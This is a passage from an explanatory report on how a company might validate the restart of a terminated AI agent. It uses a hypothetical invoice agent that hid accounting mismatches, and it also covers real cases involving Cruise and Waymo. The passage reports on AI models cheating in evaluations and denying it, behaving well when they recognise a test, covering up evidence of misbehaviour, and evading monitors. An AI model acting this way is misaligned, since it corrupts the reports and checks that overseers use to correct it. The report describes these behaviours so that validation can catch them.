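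This order delays the search for the root cause until after the robot has returned to supervised work. That may be reasonable after a suspension, when the original approval still exists. After a termination, the company should look for the cause and run its tests first, because a clerk who confirms proposals all day could easily miss a fault that nobody has explained.

The restart checklist in *TERMINATE.md* is shorter. It requires someone to document the root cause, fix it, test the fix and delete the lock file by hand before restarting the agent. According to the specification, no automation can bypass the checklist, but the sample code checks only whether the lock file exists. Anyone who deletes the file can therefore restart the agent without completing the other steps, and nobody has to approve the restart.

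*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for each use of an AI system. An assessor scores the use from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score has to reach its threshold, so high accuracy can't make up for a missing off switch. This is a good rule, but the risk score needs correcting. Saparning defines it as expected harm yet requires it to be high, so presumably the scale should be reversed. The proposal also describes how to revoke a licence but not how to earn one back.

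NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* covers the security and privacy of computer systems. It is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for companies. A senior official authorises each system, often until a set date, and may have to authorise it again when that date arrives or after an event such as a security breach.

The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system that has been through a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using it. If a system continues to learn, the resulting changes don't require a new assessment as long as the provider planned and documented them at the first one. For most uses listed in Annex III, providers carry out the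 assessment themselves.

The July amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, did not change this rule. But it postponed the requirements checked in an assessment, so the rule will have little practical effect before December 2027.

| Scheme | What starts the process | Main gap for a terminated agent | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eide and Holt's recovery stages | A robot loses authority | No pass marks or number of tests | No, it is a proposal |
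| *TERMINATE.md* checklist | A "permanent" shutdown | Nobody has to approve the restart | No, it is a voluntary file format |
| Saparning's licence | Someone wants to use an AI system | No way back after revocation | No, it is a proposal |
| NIST reauthorisation | An end date or a trigger event | Covers security and privacy but not whether the purpose is sound | Only on US federal agencies |
| EU conformity assessment | A substantial modification to a high-risk system | Restarting an unchanged system doesn't trigger it | Yes, but the requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

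None of these schemes binds the company in the example, because it is not a federal agency and matching invoices is not a high-risk use under the Act.

### Who applies, and who has to prove the case

The applicant should be the person who will be responsible for the agent's daily work. The agent can't apply for itself, though its software may draft the technical proposal. The finance manager, as approver, can have others prepare the decision but must make it personally. NIST has the same rule for authorising officials, who can delegate almost everything but not the decision to accept the risk.

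The applicant bears the burden of proof. Once the company has terminated the mission, the agent stays stopped even if nobody shows that it is dangerous. The applicant also wants the benefits of a restart and usually has the best access to the agent's records. If missing records counted in the applicant's favour, a team could improve its chances by keeping fewer of them.

Eide and Holt make it harder to widen a robot's authority than to narrow it, because a company can recover from an unnecessary restriction but may not be able to undo the harm caused by too much authority. The same reasoning applies to a restart.

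A cautious validator can block useful work by asking for more evidence. The validator should therefore have a deadline for each step and give any refusal in writing, with a list of the missing evidence. The applicant has to show that the risk is acceptably low, not zero.

### Proof that the old mission is closed

If the old agent can still post entries while the validator tests the new one, nobody will know which of them made a given mistake. The applicant therefore submits the revocation record, the reports from the systems that fenced off the old mission, and a list of actions whose outcome is unknown.

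If something is still open, the application waits. If a system can't confirm that something has stopped, the validator may accept a block elsewhere. In the example, an outside email service can't confirm whether one scheduled message is still pending. The company has closed the agent's mailbox, and its own email server now rejects anything from that address, so the validator lets the application proceed.

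The validator should also look for permissions that remain after the revocation. South warns that a revoked agent identity may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. The company should remove the old identity from every access list but keep the archived record for investigators. *OpenAgenet* proposes a network in which a revocation reaches directories gradually, so a company that uses such directories should check them again a few days later.

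### The cause, the purpose and the changes

On 14 December the applicant submits a report on the cause. Investigators ran the old agent in a copy of the accounting system. When it had more than 150 mismatches and a deadline, it hid some of them in 9 of 20 runs. After the investigators deleted the procedures it had written for itself, it hid none in another 20 runs. This is good evidence that the saved procedures were responsible, though 20 runs can't rule out a second cause.

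If the investigators had found no cause, the applicant could have replaced every part that might contain the fault. But if the fault might be in something the company can't replace or test, the application should stop.

Next, the applicant has to show that the work still needs an agent. The old approval is weak evidence of this, since circumstances have changed. The applicant expects about 3,000 mismatches from the third and fourth quarters to be open in March. A bookkeeper spending 20 minutes on each would need 1,000 hours, which would cost $50,000 at $50 an hour. The validation should cost about $25,000, so applying is worthwhile. If there were only 600 mismatches, the bookkeeper would cost $10,000 and the company should drop the application.

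The applicant then lists everything that differs from the old agent. The rebuilt agent has an empty memory, the workflow rules that staff last reviewed in September, and a new sub-agent. A person must read each procedure before the rebuilt agent can save it. The goal has changed from emptying the mismatch list to resolving or reporting every mismatch.

It is easy to miss something in a rebuild. Chen and colleagues would have the company check the original memory and also summaries, search indexes, permissions, stored plans, shared files and outside outputs, such as the false ledger entries.

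The model's provider may know of faults that the company doesn't. From December 2027, if a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by changing someone else's system, the EU AI Act will require the original provider to tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. This duty won't apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

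### What old evidence is still good for

NIST encourages officials to reuse as much earlier evidence as they can. Earlier results count if they are relevant to the official's current questions and if qualified, suitably independent assessors produced them to appropriate standards. A new authorisation can then be as simple as updating the documents on one problem, or as thorough as the first.

Eide and Holt are stricter. Scores from before a recertification don't carry over, but the original logs remain, and the confirmed failure that led to the recertification becomes a required test.

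Each approach suits different evidence. If the accounting system hasn't changed, an earlier test showing that it rejects entries over $500 is still useful. A test showing that the old agent handled invoices well is weak evidence that the rebuilt one will. Evidence of failure should never expire, because a new agent may have the same weakness.

### Testing under present conditions

Eide and Holt point out that a robot's surroundings can change so much that its certification no longer means anything, even if the robot stays the same. The same can happen to an agent in an office. If the company changes its ledger software on 1 January, the validator has to test the agent with the new software. The tests should also include fourth-quarter invoices, which the old mission didn't cover.

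The validator should look at the worst results as well as the average. Eide and Holt compare a system that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once collapsed to 0.20 with one that consistently scores 0.60. The first has the better average, but its collapse may matter most.

Some qualities are hard to test because the assessors don't agree. Eide and Holt measure agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For safety-critical qualities, they require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 0.80. In a hypothetical pilot, assessors reach only 0.58 when judging whether a robot preserves a patient's dignity while moving them into a wheelchair. The robot therefore gets no certificate for dignity, and a person has to supervise that part of every transfer. The invoice company could have a person approve every email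 to a supplier if its assessors can't agree on which emails are fair.

Skilled people should also try to make the agent fail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test of safeguards against misuse in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system. None of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the system was open to the public, several people did so within five days.

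### How many clean runs are enough

Let p be the chance that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

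p ≈ 3/n.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

These are upper limits, so the real rate may be much lower. A single failure in the series raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

The validator has to set the number of runs in advance and count every series. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs and the team starts a new series of 300 runs after each failure. The chance of a series with no failures is only 5% at the first attempt but about 40% within ten attempts, so reporting only the clean series would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

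A test that allows no failures in 300 runs can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing this test. The validator could instead plan about 475 runs and allow one failure. This would also support a 1% limit on the failure rate, and the good agent would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%.

Repeating a test doesn't always add an independent run. Suppose the validator runs 30 invoices ten times each. An agent that can read an invoice once can probably read it again, so these 300 runs contain less information than 300 different invoices. A common correction is

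effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of runs per invoice and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper limit is 5.5% instead of 1%. If the ten results are always the same, the validator has only 30 effective runs.

Runs also depend on one another if the agent remembers earlier ones, if all the invoices come from one supplier's template, or if the same faulty program grades every run. The validator should therefore start each run with a fresh copy of the agent, vary the cases and have people check some of the grades. Even independent runs support a claim only about the conditions tested, so an agent could pass three thousand runs on short lists and still fail on long ones.

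The validator in the example therefore runs two series of tests. The first uses 300 old mismatches from 300 suppliers. The rebuilt agent hides none of them, so its rate of hidden mismatches is probably below 1%, which could still mean as many as 30 in the 3,000 it would handle. The second series recreates the conditions of the original failure with 60 different long lists and tight deadlines. The agent passes all 60, so its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 5%.

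A repeat of the original failure could cost the company $2 million, and 5% of that is $100,000, or twice what the bookkeeper would cost. The validator could demand 600 long runs, which would lower the limit to 0.5% and the expected loss to $10,000. The validator could also reduce the possible harm. If the accounting system accepts at most 50 entries a day of up to $100 each, and a bookkeeper checks them every evening, a repeat could put no more than $5,000 of false entries in the ledger before someone noticed. With $15,000 for the clean-up, the harm would be at most $20,000, and 5% of that is $1,000.

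The evening checks would take about 100 hours in total and cost about $5,000. The validator chooses the limits and the checks, which also protect the company against faults that no test covered.

### Shadow mode and the supervised trial

The agent works with real invoices during the trial, so it needs a mandate before the company has approved the full mission. The finance manager approves a short trial mission that expires on 5 February and lets the agent read invoices and propose entries but not post them.

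In those two weeks the agent makes 200 proposals, and a clerk accepts 197. The other three have the wrong account code. The validator had decided to allow at most 2% ordinary errors and no hidden mismatches, so the agent passes with an error rate of 1.5%.

For the supervised trial, the agent needs permission to post entries, so the finance manager approves a second mission with a limit of $100 per entry. The agent now acts without waiting for the clerk, who watches and can stop it. It posts 300 entries in three weeks. One correction of $60 goes to the wrong supplier, and the bookkeeper reverses it that evening. The trial continues because this is an ordinary error, but it would have ended at once if the agent had hidden a mismatch.

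On the last afternoon, an administrator revokes the trial mission without warning the team, rather than letting it expire. Eight seconds later, the accounting system rejects the agent's next entry. The trial had to end that day anyway, so the drill disrupts very little.

### The audit and the approval

By March the validator has a thick file, which can give a false sense of security. Frimpong uses the term "paper compliance" for governance that looks strong in documents but doesn't work in practice. The auditor should therefore check some of the file against the original logs. One useful exercise is to trace a refused action, as Surapani and colleagues do, from the human instruction, through the check that stopped it, to the audit record. If the auditor can't do this for one of the agent's refused entries, the company may be unable to investigate the next failure.

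Saparning would also give every document a digital fingerprint and refuse to score an application until all the required evidence is present. But the fingerprints can't show that a document was true in the first place.

NIST's authorisation decision is a good template for the approval. It records the decision, the conditions, an end date or review schedule, and any events that will trigger a review. On 8 March the finance manager approves the successor mission, with a new identifier and a link to the old record. The agent may post up to 50 entries a day of at most $100 each until 30 June. A new model, new ledger software or a change of approver will trigger a review, and a single hidden mismatch will suspend the mission. The agent has to pass larger corrections to a bookkeeper, so at first it will save less than promised in the application.

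If the first month goes well, the finance manager can approve a new mission on 5 April with a $250 limit, and another on 3 May with a $500 limit. Eide and Holt would let good results qualify an agent for a review, but never widen its authority automatically. The results may have improved because the work got easier or because the agent learned to satisfy the measurements. If the April invoices were unusually simple, the finance manager should wait another month.

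### How the requirements differ by ground

The invoice agent's purpose was corrupted, which calls for the longest validation. The other grounds need different evidence.

| | Mandate gone | Purpose forbidden | Purpose corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to change | Someone with the right to do so grants a new mandate | The law changes, or the applicant proposes a different mission | The applicant rebuilds the agent from clean parts |
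| Old test results | The validator can reuse most of them if the agent and conditions are the same | The validator can reuse those for the lawful parts | They count against the old agent but not for the new one |
| New tests | A short check under present conditions | Attempts to make the agent do the forbidden work | The original failure, followed by a full series |
| Trials | A few days may be enough | Long enough to confirm that the forbidden part is gone | Several weeks |

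If the company had ended the mission only because the project was on hold, a new mandate and a week of checks might be enough. No number of clean runs can replace the mandate. The person granting the new mandate should also know why the old one ended, in case the reason still applies.

For a forbidden purpose, a lawyer should confirm that the change in the law is already in force, since a bill or a minister's promise isn't enough. If the call centre in Dublin applied for its narrower, transcript-only mission instead, the validator would confirm that the agent can't open the recordings, then try to get it to report on an employee's mood anyway. If the agent did so, a good accuracy score wouldn't make up for it.

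When more than one ground applies, the successor has to meet the requirements for each. If the invoice agent had concealed mismatches and the company had also dropped the project, a rebuilt agent would still need a new mandate.

### Setting the conditions before or after the termination

A company could write its restart conditions before anything goes wrong, or wait until it knows why the mission ended. Conditions written early are harder to adjust in favour of a popular project. Saparning calls for written decision rules, with a record of each version, so that nobody can change them to fit a result. Agreeing on remedies in a contract beforehand, as *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends, also saves companies from negotiating them during a dispute.

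But a company can't write a good test for a failure it hasn't imagined. Before November, nobody at the invoice company would have thought to test long lists with tight deadlines. A team that knows the conditions years ahead can also prepare for the test without making the agent safer.

Finke examines the same problem for international agreements that would limit AI development, asking, for example, when governments should relax a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke surveyed major treaties on arms and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its goal. Their provisions on ending mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

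Finke thinks a good condition should reflect the real risk and be easy to verify, but these aims often conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that is little evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is better evidence but harder to judge. Companies that want the cap lifted would work to meet the agreement's condition, whether or not this reduced the risk. If the condition was a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

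Finke therefore recommends first settling who will write the conditions, and settling the conditions themselves later. The agreement would set up a new organisation at the start and give it five years to propose conditions, which would then need the governments' approval. Meanwhile, the cap would stay in force and everyone could learn from its effects. If the governments couldn't agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

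The division of work in Finke's plan suits a restart, although treaties between states are very different from a company's rules for its own software and nobody has tried the plan. Before any mission begins, the company should decide who may apply, who will act as validator, which steps are mandatory and how long each may take. It can also set minimum standards, such as 300 clean runs. Once investigators have reported on the cause, the validator adds tests for that failure. In the example, the validator sets the 60 long lists on 16 December, before the applicant starts rebuilding the agent and well before anyone has results to protect.

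The default should differ from Finke's, under which the cap ends and AI development can resume if governments can't agree on an extension. If the company's validator and applicant can't agree on the conditions by the deadline, the agent should stay stopped, because its old authority has already ended.

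## How a new validation can approve the wrong agent

The finance manager approved the invoice agent's successor mission on 8 March because the evidence was good. A bad agent can sometimes produce equally good evidence, but the ways this happens are familiar enough that a validator can check for each one.

### Blaming the wrong part

In the example, investigators blamed the procedures that the old agent had written for itself, because the agent hid no mismatches in 20 runs without them. If a second fault made the agent hide mismatches in one run out of ten, the chance of missing it in 20 runs would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. People also tend to accept the explanation that requires the least work to fix. Deleting a few procedures takes minutes, whereas blaming the model would mean replacing it and starting the tests again.

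When a diagnosis is wrong, the fault often returns in another form. The rebuilt agent might stop hiding mismatches but mark dozens of them "awaiting supplier" and never look at them again. Sometimes the dates reveal the mistake earlier. If the agent saved the procedures in October, they can't have caused it to hide a mismatch in September.

The best guard is to test the explanation in both directions. Once deleting the procedures stops the fault, the investigators should load them into the rebuilt agent, in a copy of the accounting system, and see whether the fault returns. If it doesn't, something else in the old agent or its surroundings probably contributed.

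Investigators also need logs that the agent couldn't alter. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of publications by a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.

### Testing only for the last failure

A team that has spent weeks on one failure tends to test for that failure. The old invoice agent hid mismatches when it had more than 150 of them and was working to a deadline. An engineer who knows the test lists could add the instruction "never hide a mismatch on a list of more than 150". The agent would then pass every test and might still hide mismatches on a list of 140.

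The tester should look for a success rate that drops when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the list or the wording of the deadline. The validator can announce the number and type of tests before the rebuild, but should keep the lists secret. The tests should also include some failures that the old agent never had.

The controls around the agent need testing as well. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. An invoice agent could pass all its tests even though the accounting system had stopped enforcing the entry limit. Outsiders can be good at finding such gaps. METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking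 OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Suppose the validator tests the invoice agent on old mismatches in a copy of the ledger, and the copy includes the corrections that bookkeepers made later. The agent could get a perfect score by copying those corrections. NIST calls this solution contamination, which means that the agent solves a task with information that the tester didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in real work.

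Shortcuts of this kind are common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports them in all of AISI's capability evaluations. AISI counts any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, which had 475 runs per model. The rates include 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

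These rates don't predict how often a model would cheat at bookkeeping. But if the invoice agent cheated in 9.1% of runs, a series of 300 would contain about 27 shortcuts, and a validator who looked only at the scores would count them all as passes. The validator should count those runs as failures rather than discard them, because the agent may cheat mainly when it can't do the task, and discarding them would then leave the easier runs.

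To catch shortcuts, the validator can include some mismatches that nobody could resolve, such as an invoice for an order that doesn't exist. The agent should report these, so marking one "resolved" reveals a shortcut. The validator should also read a sample of the full transcripts, including those of successful runs. Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less useful. CyberScoop reported that in AISI's tests, models failed to acknowledge their cheating, and when users challenged them, less than half said that breaking the rules was wrong. However, transcript review can also miss cheating. NIST had people confirm each case that its transcript review tool detected, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

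### Behaving well because it is a test

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) indicates that models may notice when somebody is testing them. Clean test results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

Let a be the share of tests that the agent recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Only the other runs reveal anything, so the upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate becomes

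3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If the agent recognises none of the tests, 300 clean runs put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%. If it recognises 80% of them, the limit rises to 5%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs can show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real.

Nobody can measure *a* very well, so more testing is a poor answer. The validator can use real invoices, leave words like "trial" out of the agent's instructions, and mix test cases into the agent's ordinary queue after the approval. The company should also keep some protection that works whatever the agent believes, such as a limit of 50 entries a day in the accounting system or the bookkeeper's evening check.

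### Changing the model after the approval

The finance manager's approval makes a new model a reason for review, but this only helps if somebody knows the model has changed. A provider may update a model without changing its name, or an engineer may switch to a cheaper one. A switch could matter, since GPT-5.4 cheated about one and a half times as often as Claude Opus 4.7 in the AISI tests that The Next Web reported.

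The company should ask the provider for a fixed version, record that version in the approval, and set its own system to block the agent from starting on any other. If the provider offers no fixed version, the company can run the same 20 test invoices every night and check whether the results change.

A single error shouldn't stop the agent, because it made ordinary errors in 1.5% of its proposals during shadow mode. At that rate, it would make two or more errors in one night about once in 28 nights. At 10%, it would do so on about three nights in five. Two errors in one night are therefore a reasonable signal to suspend the mission and find out what has changed. The nightly invoices should also change occasionally, in case the agent remembers them.

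### Letting the applicant control the validator

An honest validator can still see only what the applicant wants to show. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The review looked for evidence that the checker was separate from the part of the system that acted, or used meaningfully different evidence. Running the same model again didn't automatically count.

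| What the document describes | Clearly present, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A check placed before an important action | 6 |
| An independent validator | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo say their review does not estimate how common such controls are. Many systems may have controls that their documents don't mention, and some of the papers were about other matters. They also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one person did the main coding. The review does show that readers of these documents can usually find out what an agent did, but rarely who checked it independently.

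A second AI model can be a poor validator if it has the same records and goal as the first, because it may miss the same things. A person who reads only the agent's summary has a similar problem. Shi and DiFranzo recommend stating who or what validates, what evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens when the check fails. For the invoice agent, the validator could get entries directly from the ledger and statements from the suppliers themselves.

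A validator can also depend on the people who want the approval for money and career prospects. If the head of accounts payable chooses the validator, pays for the work and might hire them again next year, the validator risks losing future work by refusing approval. Warning signs include a validator who has never refused anything and findings that become milder between the first draft and the final report.

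### What outside assessors are allowed to do

AI developers have recently let outside assessors into their offices, on terms that show how an assessor's independence can be limited even when everyone is open about the limits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

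OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The table compares the agreements' publication terms.

| Assessor | Can the developer block a report? | What can it redact? | Can it delay publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
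| METR at Anthropic | No | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Press accounts mention no such right |
| METR at OpenAI | No | Confidential information | It can request a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No, but what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | It can request a delay |
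| Transluce at OpenAI | Only results about models that OpenAI hasn't released | Intellectual property and other non-public information | It can request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information | It can request a delay |

The Anthropic terms come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), which also quotes the company as saying that METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo and describes Goodfire's work. A delay can have a good purpose. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

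Redaction can still remove most of what a reader needs to check a conclusion. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider right than the one in the table, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know that evidence was removed but can't check the conclusions against it.

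Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially to be independent, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Even so, in May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and publicly said that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because a critical review doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

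An assessor's access matters as much as its freedom to publish. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides each request for further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

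Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that other researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

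The published terms mostly cover what assessors may see and say, but a validator of restarts also needs the power to keep the agent stopped by refusing approval. The validator must be able to copy logs without going through the applicant, speak to any clerk in private, and test the exact version that will run. Someone other than the applicant should appoint the validator and pay the same fee whatever the result. If the applicant withholds something, the validator should treat that step as failed, because an applicant may prefer to withhold evidence if the result is only an "inconclusive" finding.

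The right to publish matters less inside a company, as long as the approver gets the whole report. A small company may have no one independent enough to do the job, but it could hire an outside accountant for the finance questions and a security tester for the rest.

### Letting a deadline decide

Suppose the auditors need the invoice company's accounts by 31 March. If the agent fails a test in February, the applicant will say that there is no time for another series of tests and no other way to finish the accounts. The validator may then reduce the number of runs or reclassify the failure as an ordinary error. The clearest sign of this deadline pressure is a pass mark that changes after the results come in. Another sign is an announced start date that stays the same when the tests run late.

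The company can remove much of the pressure by keeping the alternative available. Clearing 3,000 mismatches by hand takes about 1,000 hours. If the work started on 11 January, it would need two or three full-time bookkeepers, rather than the seven it would need from 8 March, which the company probably couldn't find at short notice. The total hours would be the same, and if the agent did pass, the bookkeepers could hand over whatever remained.

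Outside assessments have deadlines too. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, and validators should do the same. If time runs out before the long-list tests, validators should mark them "not tested" in the report, and the agent should stay stopped or return only to work that doesn't depend on those tests.

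### When the process is too heavy

These safeguards take time and money, and a company that adopted them all for every agent could keep out safe agents. If validating the invoice agent cost more than the $45,000 it would save after the cost of the evening checks, applying wouldn't be worthwhile, even if the agent never made a mistake.

People may also bypass a process they can't finish, for example by renaming the old agent or running an unregistered one. Others may complete the steps without paying attention. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests cause fatigue and superficial consent, and they would focus human attention on actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. During shadow mode, the validator can check whether the clerk is still reading the agent's proposals by planting a few wrong ones and counting how many the clerk catches.

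Several figures would show that the process has become too heavy:

- Few teams apply after a termination, although the work still needs doing.
- Most refusals are for missing paperwork and not for faults in the agent.
- Applications take longer than the missions they are for.
- Security staff find more unregistered agents after the rules become stricter.

None of these is conclusive by itself. Teams may also stop applying because bookkeepers turned out to be cheaper, and security staff may find more agents by looking harder.

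The company could test the validation more directly by submitting two agents without telling the validator which is which. One would have a long record of good work on similar invoices, and the other would be a copy of the old invoice agent with its bad procedures intact. If the good agent fails, the requirements are probably too strict. If the bad one passes, the company should recheck every agent that the same tests have approved.

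## Restarts decided by regulators and AI companies

The invoice company's restart is hypothetical, but regulators and companies have made similar decisions about real systems. Four examples are Cruise's and Waymo's driverless cars, Rite Aid's facial recognition and Anthropic's tests of its own models. In none of them was an AI agent's mission permanently ended and followed by a new validation. The cars are the closest to agents because they choose and carry out their own actions.

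### Cruise's driverless cars

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it, and travelled about 20 feet before stopping again.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One ground given in the order for the testing permit (California DMV, 2023) is that the car moved again after first stopping, which may have injured the pedestrian further. The other is that Cruise failed to disclose this movement when it met the DMV the day after the accident. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended at the first stop. They learned of the later movement from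 another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise said at the time that it had shown the department the whole video. But in November 2024 it admitted to US prosecutors that it had given federal regulators a false report on the accident, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing without a driver. The car in the accident was running under the first. According to the order, the test cars might have the same fault, which is a good reason to stop them too. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver (a person at the wheel who can take over), so it could still gather evidence for a return.

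To return, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the department had given Cruise the steps for applying and would not approve an application until Cruise had completed them to the department's satisfaction. The statement didn't list the steps, so outsiders couldn't tell how far Cruise had got. The statement set no time limit.

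Cruise might have had to satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission as well as the DMV. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) noted that the two agencies had overlapping authority over driverless cars.

Cruise never got its driverless permits back. In 2024 it returned to the road in a few places with people at the wheel, but on 10 December, 413 days after the suspension, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The service ended for good even though regulators had only suspended its permits, and its closure does not show that the cars were beyond repair.

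### Waymo's cars on freeways

Waymo's restriction is narrower. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred its driverless cars from all California freeways but let them keep driving on other streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two incidents behind the order. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 where people were working. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

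The DMV's reason was that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because its cars kept entering active construction zones. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then also stopped freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

This was the second stop of the year for a similar fault. The federal road safety regulator counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled the affected cars for a software update in June. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes the company calling both steps voluntary, although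 the DMV refers to "prior restrictions" after incidents on 18 May. KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported on 30 July that the cars were back on freeways, with software better at recognising construction zones and choosing routes.

About 14 weeks later, three cars drove into the closure on Route 101. The restart had failed, at least by the DMV's account, and some arithmetic shows why such a failure is hard to rule out in advance. Thirteen cases in 61 days is about 1.5 a week. If the update had changed nothing, the cars had driven as much as before and the cases were independent, the chance of two weeks without a case would have been

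e^(−13 × 14/61) ≈ 5%.

Two weeks without an incursion would therefore have been fair evidence that the update helped. But by the same rule as for clean test runs, Waymo would have needed nine months without one to show with 95% confidence that incursions now happened less than once every three months. Few companies would wait that long. Waymo could get evidence sooner by recreating many different closures on a test track.

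According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV now requires Waymo to repair the last fault and also provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. The DMV will review the evidence before deciding whether the robotaxis can return to freeways, but it gave no date for a decision when the order became public on 17 November. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

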